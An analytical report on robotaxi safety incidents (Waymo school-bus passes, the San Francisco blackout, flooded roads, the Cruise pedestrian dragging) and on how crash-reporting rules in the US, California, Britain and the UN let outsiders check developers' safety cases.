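A Waymo software update released on 20 August 2025 made its cars worse at responding to stopped school buses. The update changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and within weeks some of them were driving past buses that had stopped for children. Robotaxis also responded badly to a blackout, a flooded road and an earlier crash involving Cruise. Neither company has published its full safety case, so outsiders can only infer from the cars' behaviour which assumptions failed.

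### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo explained why in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have long had a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off.

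This suggests that Waymo assumed a change to one part of its software would leave an older rule working as before, which is the small-change pitfall. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* asks whether the behaviour was new or had previously gone unnoticed. According to the filing, it was new. Koopman argues that, if so, Waymo's earlier miles came from different software and did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses.

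Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and carried on. That month an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a school bus, which led NHTSA to investigate, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The fullest evidence came from Austin, where cameras on the buses film vehicles that pass illegally. The school district had documented 19 passes by early December. In one, according to The Robot Report, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six passes, but Koopman notes that reports from there depended on somebody happening to see the car.

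No car hit anyone, so the fault did not affect Waymo's low overall crash rate, and crash statistics could not have revealed it. The 19 passes without a collision also don't show that passing a bus is safe, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a collision risk as high as 15% per pass.

Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October, installed it between 5 and 17 November, and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The school district reported five illegal passes of school buses in November, after Waymo had told it about software updates, and asked the company to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo refused because it believed the updated cars did better than human drivers. Some of the cars involved in the five passes may not have had the final fix yet,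 but that cannot explain what happened in January.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus picking up students in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes what followed. The car contacted *remote assistance*, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice but does not drive it. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

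The car's behaviour here suggests a second assumption, that a human will give the right answer when the software is unsure. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven companies, says that all seven claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and finds that this event casts doubt on the claim. The claim is more believable when the car can check the advice itself. If an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can reject the path. But if the car has to ask whether a bus's signals are active, it can't overrule a wrong answer because it has no reliable reading of its own.

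A developer could measure this risk by regularly sending agents recordings of buses whose signals are known to be on and counting the wrong answers. The developer's ordinary log is less useful for this because it may repeat the agent's mistake. In this case, the bus's camera provided an independent record. The developer could also reduce the risk by making the car stay put unless two agents agree.

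Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, so human drivers set a low standard. Koopman nevertheless roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than theirs. Settling the disagreement would require comparing the two groups' illegal passes per stopped bus encountered.

The NTSB and NHTSA are both still investigating, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. NHTSA closed its first inquiry and on 6 November 2026 opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the agency keeps the total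 number of incidents confidential. A query is not a finding that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a stopped school bus illegally without being cited.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation caused a backlog, so some cars waited in place and added to the congestion.

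The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 of the cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that 1,593 stoppages occurred there. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

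The stoppages suggest an assumption that help would always arrive quickly. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, told Senator Markey that a lorry must stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Waymo told the same inquiry that its agents answered requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. It had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, and it set staffing levels from projections by city, time of day and mileage. Such projections work well as long as each car's need for help is largely independent of the others'.

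A simple calculation shows why the average is misleading. Suppose 20 agents are free to deal with dark signals and each request takes one minute, so that together they can answer 20 a minute. Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings produced a request, the average over the 11 hours from noon would be about 11 a minute, little more than half of what the agents can handle. Now suppose that 1,500 of the requests arrive within a single hour:

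| | During the peak hour | During the other ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Requests arriving per minute | 25 | 9.2 |
| Requests answered per minute at full capacity | 20 | 20 |
| Change in the queue per minute | +5 | −10.8 until it is empty |

After an hour, 300 cars are waiting at junctions, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. The queue then takes another 28 minutes to clear. The average wait across all 7,000 of the day's requests is still under two minutes, so a manager who looked only at that average would miss the backlog.

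A blackout presents hundreds of cars with the same problem at once, so their requests are not independent. If they were, about 640 would be expected in an hour, chance would rarely push that above 700, and a peak like this would practically never happen.

The cars can also lengthen the queue by blocking each other. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes this in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, and warns that delays can spiral when excess requests are handled poorly. Suppose every four requests lead to one more, because a stalled car blocks another that then needs help. The 25 requests a minute become 33, and the queue grows by 13 a minute instead of five.

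Some experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo's cars are meant to find a place to pull over if that happens. But a car waiting in a queue for an answer still has a connection. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits, which a human driver would not do, is arguably a level 3 system, not level 4. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

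Waymo's data must have shown the queue, but the public evidence came from outside the company. People posted videos of blocked junctions. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

Waymo suspended its service that evening. Within days it announced an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer checks. It later set up an open line for large emergencies and a way to prioritise urgent problems. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager told supervisors that "absolutely we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The company would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

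The update should help in the next blackout, but an earthquake or a wildfire would prompt different requests for help from hundreds of cars at once. A more general safeguard is to monitor the longest wait for remote help and the number of cars waiting, and to withdraw cars from service before either grows too large. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of cars in service if necessary. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

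### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into water too deep to cross on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car had detected that the water might be too deep and slowed down, but it did not stop. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the defect as a tendency to slow down but not stop for such water on faster roads.

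The behaviour suggests an assumption that slowing down is enough when the depth of water is uncertain. That is reasonable for a puddle, since a car that stopped for every puddle on a fast road would risk being hit from behind. The filing gives no cause, so this trade-off is only one possible explanation. If the developer measured perception alone, by counting missed floods, this case would count as a success because the sensors detected the water. The developer also needs to count how often the car stops when it should.

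A single event involving one of Waymo's own cars led to the recall. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million driverless miles by then, but few of those miles can have involved deep water on a fast road. The recall covers systems dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been present for years.

Waymo restricted the service on the same day, using weather controls and changes to its maps to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. Four days later it decided on a recall. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, described the final remedy as still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report once it had that remedy. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that Waymo has filed the amended report.

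The interim remedy reduces exposure to floods but leaves the car's response to them unchanged. Safety now depends on whether Waymo can predict where fast roads will flood. A weather forecast would not show flooding from a burst water main on a dry day, for instance. Waymo can test its predictions by counting how often its cars still encounter standing water on fast roads that were open to them.

Waymo used the same kind of remedy in November 2026, after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 vehicles. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that did not stay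 stopped for police hand signals.

### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

The oldest of the four cases had the worst outcome. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

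Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent and published a redacted version. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from it:

| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crossing ahead, and the Cruise keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The paths that the software predicts for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one |
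| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise's lane about 21.5 feet ahead, where immediate braking would have avoided contact |
| 0 | The Cruise hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already moving |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The second movement suggests that the designers assumed pulling over after a crash makes people safer. Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee minimal risk. Pulling over helps after a minor scrape in a busy lane but is dangerous if someone is under the car, so the software must correctly identify the type of collision. It had classified this one as a side impact. It also had a map error and did not recognise that the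 car was already in the outermost lane.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, which makes this the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. A camera had the woman's legs in view throughout. The car could have gone up to 100 feet, and it stopped after 20 only because its wheels were slipping. According to the review, an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

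Data from inside Cruise revealed the dragging. Remote staff saw and heard the impact within seconds, and by the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. According to a law firm's inquiry, whose findings Cruise later published, the company played or tried to play officials a video showing the dragging in briefings that day but did not mention it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise paused all its driving, updated the software and filed a recall in November.

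*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that a robotaxi should wait for remote confirmation before it moves after hitting a pedestrian. Waiting for confirmation was the problem in the blackout, but collisions are rare enough that the operator could answer these requests first. At the IIHS study's rate of 7.4 crashes of any severity per million driverless miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would send about 30 a week. Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without confirmation, which is safe only if the car can detect whether anyone is underneath.

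### Who noticed, and how quickly things changed

| Case | Signal inside the company | Signal from outside | First change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Monitoring, 22 September 2025 | Television video, bus cameras | Software fix, installed in all cars by 17 November | 56 days |
| Blackout | Queue of requests | Emergency dispatchers, videos, the mayor | Service suspended | Same day |
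| Flood | The car's own record | None reported | Fast roads restricted when floods were likely | Same day |
| Cruise | Remote staff, within seconds | None reported for the dragging | Permits suspended by the state | 22 days |

An outside signal did not guarantee a quick response, and Waymo acted on the flood without one. The speed of the response depended more on the type of change. An operator can take cars off a road within hours, but Waymo took almost eight weeks to find the school-bus fault, write a fix and install it everywhere. Restrictions can also come late, as with the freeway incidents, the first of which happened 39 days before the last three.

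Waymo could have restricted its cars around schools in the same way while it worked on the software. It restricted them for floods after one event with an empty car, but refused Austin's request after 19 school bus passes. A defender could argue that the cars crash less often than human drivers overall, so each trip they give up may put a worse driver on the road. That is a good argument against suspending the whole service, but a much weaker one against keeping the cars away from school buses for a few hours a day, because the overall crash rate is almost no evidence of how they behave around those buses.

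Outside evidence was most valuable after the fix. Waymo had found the fault, corrected it and tested the correction, and its next public statements were about success. But cameras on Austin's buses recorded another pass on 12 January. Two days later they recorded one more, of a bus on a route for children with special needs.

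## What must developers report, and can outsiders check a safety case with it?

Federal crash-reporting rules did not require Waymo to report the times its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, because the cars hit nobody. The public knows about most of these incidents only because the school district had its own cameras. Outsiders rarely have a camera in the right place, so they depend on what developers must disclose by law.

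### The federal crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required a list of named companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The current version of the order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't leave out a crash because the software handed over control just before impact. A car also counts as involved if its braking or steering contributed to a collision between other vehicles.

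| What happened | Automated car (levels 3 to 5) | Level 2 car |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage of more than $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
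| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The last row is new for automated cars, since companies originally had to report any contact. The 2025 amendment also ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and most second reports of the same crash by another company. These changes save work but make it harder to compare data from before and after the amendment. Many of the trivial bumps that Waymo used to report probably no longer qualify, so there will be fewer reports per mile in 2026 than in 2024 even if the cars are no safer.

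Crash rates can't be calculated from the data reported under the order alone. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that publishes the data, explains that companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far these drive. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes and another reports ten. If the first drove 20 million miles and the second drove one million, the first has two crashes per million miles and the second has ten, but the federal data show only the crash counts.

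Adding the mileage would not be enough. One crash can still appear in several records, which the IIHS researchers had to merge. The reporting threshold also differs from the one for human drivers. A company must report any crash it hears about, even if only from a news story or an unverified claim, whereas a driver who scrapes a bumper often does not report it. A carmaker whose vehicles send back crash data will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on owners to call, so better recording can make a level 2 system look worse.

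NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (where it was designed to operate), and the written account of the crash. Outsiders would most want these items for checking a safety case. The version would show whether a crash followed an update, and the written account would show what the car did. The public files also give only the month of each crash. Waymo released the update that caused its school bus problem on 20 August 2025, so a reader can't tell from an August 2025 crash date which software was running.

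NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation of the order. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million because its reports of the San Francisco crash had left out that its car dragged a pedestrian. But NHTSA can punish an incomplete report only if it finds out that something is missing.

NHTSA plans to propose a permanent rule to replace its crash reporting order, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. The new rule would be a good opportunity to require developers to report mileage too.

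### California's rules of April 2026

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that require companies to report the miles they drive, collisions, system failures, hard braking and *immobilisations*, in which a driverless car gets stuck. If the department publishes the mileage by company, outsiders can calculate crash rates in California for firms that have never released their driverless mileage.

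These reports replace the old counts of disengagements. According to the department's Final Statement of Reasons, commenters asked for the change because they feared having to report large numbers of routine takeovers. Counting only takeovers after a system failure removes a lot of noise, but the company decides which takeovers were the software's fault, and outsiders can't check that decision without the sensor logs.

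The definition of an immobilisation could matter just as much. It refers to "manual intervention", which includes a person getting in and driving the car away, or a remote driver moving a car that has no controls, so a car that waits in a junction for ten minutes and then drives on after a remote agent responds to its request may not count. In the San Francisco blackout, stoppages far outnumbered manual retrievals, so a report that included only the retrievals would badly understate how much the cars depended on timely help.

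Before a company can offer a commercial service, it must test with a safety driver and then without one. Each phase must cover 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. IIHS found that human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have about 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. The table shows how likely cars of different quality are to complete a phase without a crash.

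| Crash rate compared with human drivers | Crashes expected in 50,000 miles | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.1 | 90% |
| Equal | 0.2 | 82% |
| Five times | 1.0 | 36% |
| Ten times | 2.0 | 13% |

Under the zero-failure rule, driving 50,000 miles without a crash supports a claim of fewer than 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human rate. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers that distance in about two hours. The requirement for heavy vehicles is more informative, since 500,000 crash-free miles would support a limit of about 1.5 times the human rate. In the first phase, though, the record reflects the performance of both the vehicle and its safety driver.

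The test miles are more useful for measuring common events. If a car brakes hard once every 100 miles, 50,000 miles will include about 500 such events, enough to estimate their rate to within about 9%. The regulator could then check whether the rate changes when the safety driver leaves, although hard braking is an uncertain guide to crash risk.

For anything rarer, the department has to rely on the safety case. It asks for a comprehensive description of how the evidence supports the company's claims, but not for all of the evidence itself, which it says "may be highly technical and voluminous". It also dropped the word "completed" from its definition, because companies have to keep refining a safety case while the system is in use. Both decisions are sensible for an agency with limited staff, but they mean it will often judge an argument without seeing the data. It can still demand information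 about particular incidents afterwards.

Other parts of the rules create records that don't come from the developer. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and city dispatchers can time the response themselves. When officials close an area in an emergency, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Police can also issue a formal notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These records provide an independent check on how the company and its cars behave, though they wouldn't show how a car detects pedestrians.

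### Britain puts the government in charge of monitoring

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform on the road, compare their performance with a published set of safety principles, and report on it every year. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

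The second aim requires data on the trips that robotaxis replace and the miles they drive empty, because extra traffic could cancel out the benefit of safer cars. Crash reports can't provide this data.

The Act makes it an offence for a company to give false safety information or to withhold it. It also creates inspectors who, like air accident investigators, investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. It leaves later regulations to set most of the details of what data companies must supply. The leading indicators that TRL proposed in 2022 are one possible list. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

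An annual report would help outsiders most if it gave mileage and events for each operator and type of road. A single national total would have the same weakness as Tesla's old comparisons, because it would mix motorways with city streets.

### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules voted for the same technical requirements under two treaties. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the session reports, dates the vote under the 1998 treaty to 24 June, with the United States, China and the European Union among those in favour. Under that treaty, each country then decides how much of the text to put into its own law. Members of the 1958 treaty go further by accepting one another's approvals. Their version of the requirements will be UN Regulation No. 185.

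That regulation isn't in force yet. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the members of the 1958 treaty six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. That many objections are unlikely, because more than half of the 62 members took part in the June vote and all of those agreed, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

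The regulation relies heavily on the safety case. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, the manufacturer must argue that the system is free from unreasonable risk, monitor it in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities, and use what it learns to revise its hazard analysis. Auditors examine the company's safety management, and a recorder in each car stores data about the automation in a standard format. The draft sets no numerical limits on performance, and one of its requirements is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision".

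These duties come closer than the American ones to supporting a safety case, because they connect events on the road to the case's argument. But the reports go to authorities, and the draft does not specify who else may read the recorder's data. The draft also requires an independent review of the safety case, but leaves open whether the reviewer must come from outside the company.

Remote assistance is the most obvious gap in the first version, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists it among the subjects not addressed. In October 2026, Britain suggested that the working group consider what a car should do when expected remote support does not arrive, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026). Cars in San Francisco had faced this situation ten months earlier.

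The same meeting discussed safety performance indicators. The European Commission had tested several on recordings of everyday American driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead identified the crash about 88% of the time. Because crashes are rare, an indicator with roughly this accuracy could still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 80% of crashes and wrongly flags 20% of normal stretches, and that one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash. The operator would then get about 25,000 false alarms for every crash the indicator caught. Such an indicator could help compare large groups of trips, but an authority that asked for a report on every alarm would get more reports than it could handle.

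### Which assumptions can an outsider test?

The table compares the four regimes. Britain's entries are short because so much depends on regulations under the Act.

| Assumption about | US federal order | California | Britain | UN regulation | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Conditions at each crash, no mileage | Mileage | Left to regulations | Description of the operational design domain, monitoring by the manufacturer | Outsiders can calculate rates per mile where mileage is public; only the developer can count how often its cars meet scooters or floods |
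| Behaviour | Crashes | Crashes, hard braking, police notices | Yearly comparison with safety principles | Reports of safety-relevant events | Outsiders can count crashes and visible offences; only the developer can find missed detections |
| Human help | Nothing unless there is a crash | Immobilisations, response to emergency calls | Left to regulations | Remote assistance postponed | Outsiders can time calls and count stalled cars; only the operator can see the queue |
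| Change | Software version, which may be confidential | System failures, a safety case that companies keep refining | Left to regulations | Audits of safety management, lessons from service | Outsiders may notice a jump in crashes; only the developer knows exactly what changed |

In every row, outsiders are more likely to notice that something went wrong than to confirm that an assumption holds. For example, a camera on a bus can prove that a Waymo drove past the bus, but no public record can show that two safeguards fail independently, or that a car detects children as well at dusk as at noon.

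Outsiders also lack the thresholds that companies set for their safety performance indicators. If a Californian report shows that a company's cars brake hard three times per 1,000 miles, outsiders can't tell whether the company's safety case allowed for one or ten. The data may be worrying, but outsiders can't use them to refute a claim they haven't seen.

### What developers object to

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members include most carmakers selling in America, urged the United States to vote for the UN draft but sent NHTSA a long list of objections to it. Some concern the burden on companies, which already report crashes and possible defects under other American rules and do not want to report the same events twice. The alliance also says that documentation diverts engineers from safety work, that small firms would suffer most, and that the draft contains no cost-benefit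 analysis.

The alliance has a good case against duplicate reports and some of the thresholds. The draft could count a crash as serious because somebody sought "medical attention", which might mean buying a bandage at a pharmacy. A robotaxi may also need a tow truck after a gentle bump that damaged a sensor. The alliance wants the thresholds to match the federal order, which would make data from several countries easier to combine. But the order doesn't require mileage, so copying it exactly would leave mileage out, even though a company that tracks every car could easily report a monthly total.

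Cost is a more serious objection to the safety case itself. The alliance doubts that any government has the expertise to assess one in the depth the draft envisages, and would prefer audits and monitoring after launch to approval beforehand. Governments may well lack that expertise, but if a system's first failures could kill someone, this is also a reason to pay for qualified outside reviewers.

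Trade secrets are another concern, because a full safety case reveals design choices, test methods and suppliers. Regulators have partly accepted this. California asks for a description rather than all the evidence, and NHTSA allows three confidential fields on its crash form. NHTSA rejects the argument for the other fields because police reports and public databases already contain that kind of information. There seems to be little reason to keep mileage secret, since Waymo publishes its own without revealing how its software works. Those figures made the insurers' comparison at IIHS possible.

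The alliance also warns that American courts could force companies to hand over their internal safety analyses. A good safety case lists the ways its own claims could be false, and a lawyer could present each of these as something the company knew and ignored. Engineers who fear this will write down fewer doubts, which would encourage the confirmation bias that critics found in the Nimrod's safety case. One solution would be to protect honest analyses of possible failures from use in court, but not counts of what actually happened.

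Companies worry about misleading comparisons too. The UN draft requires a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful" human, and the alliance points out that nobody has agreed how to measure that. It would rather use the absence of "unreasonable risk" as the standard, but nobody has put a number on that either. The alliance quotes NHTSA's admission that the data and methods for a performance standard do not yet exist. Their absence justifies collecting the data as much as it justifies caution in setting a pass mark.

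Raw crash counts are misleading, and the alliance's members have reason to complain about them, but publishing less data would not fix this. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to oversight, and Lin and colleagues want independent replication where feasible. Publishing mileage alongside crash counts would help with both oversight and replication.

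NHTSA is collecting comments until 31 July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and data reporting. A modest change would be to ask developers to publish their main claims and the threshold for each, while keeping the supporting evidence confidential. If Waymo had done this, Austin's school district could have compared its 19 recorded passes with the number that Waymo's safety case allowed.
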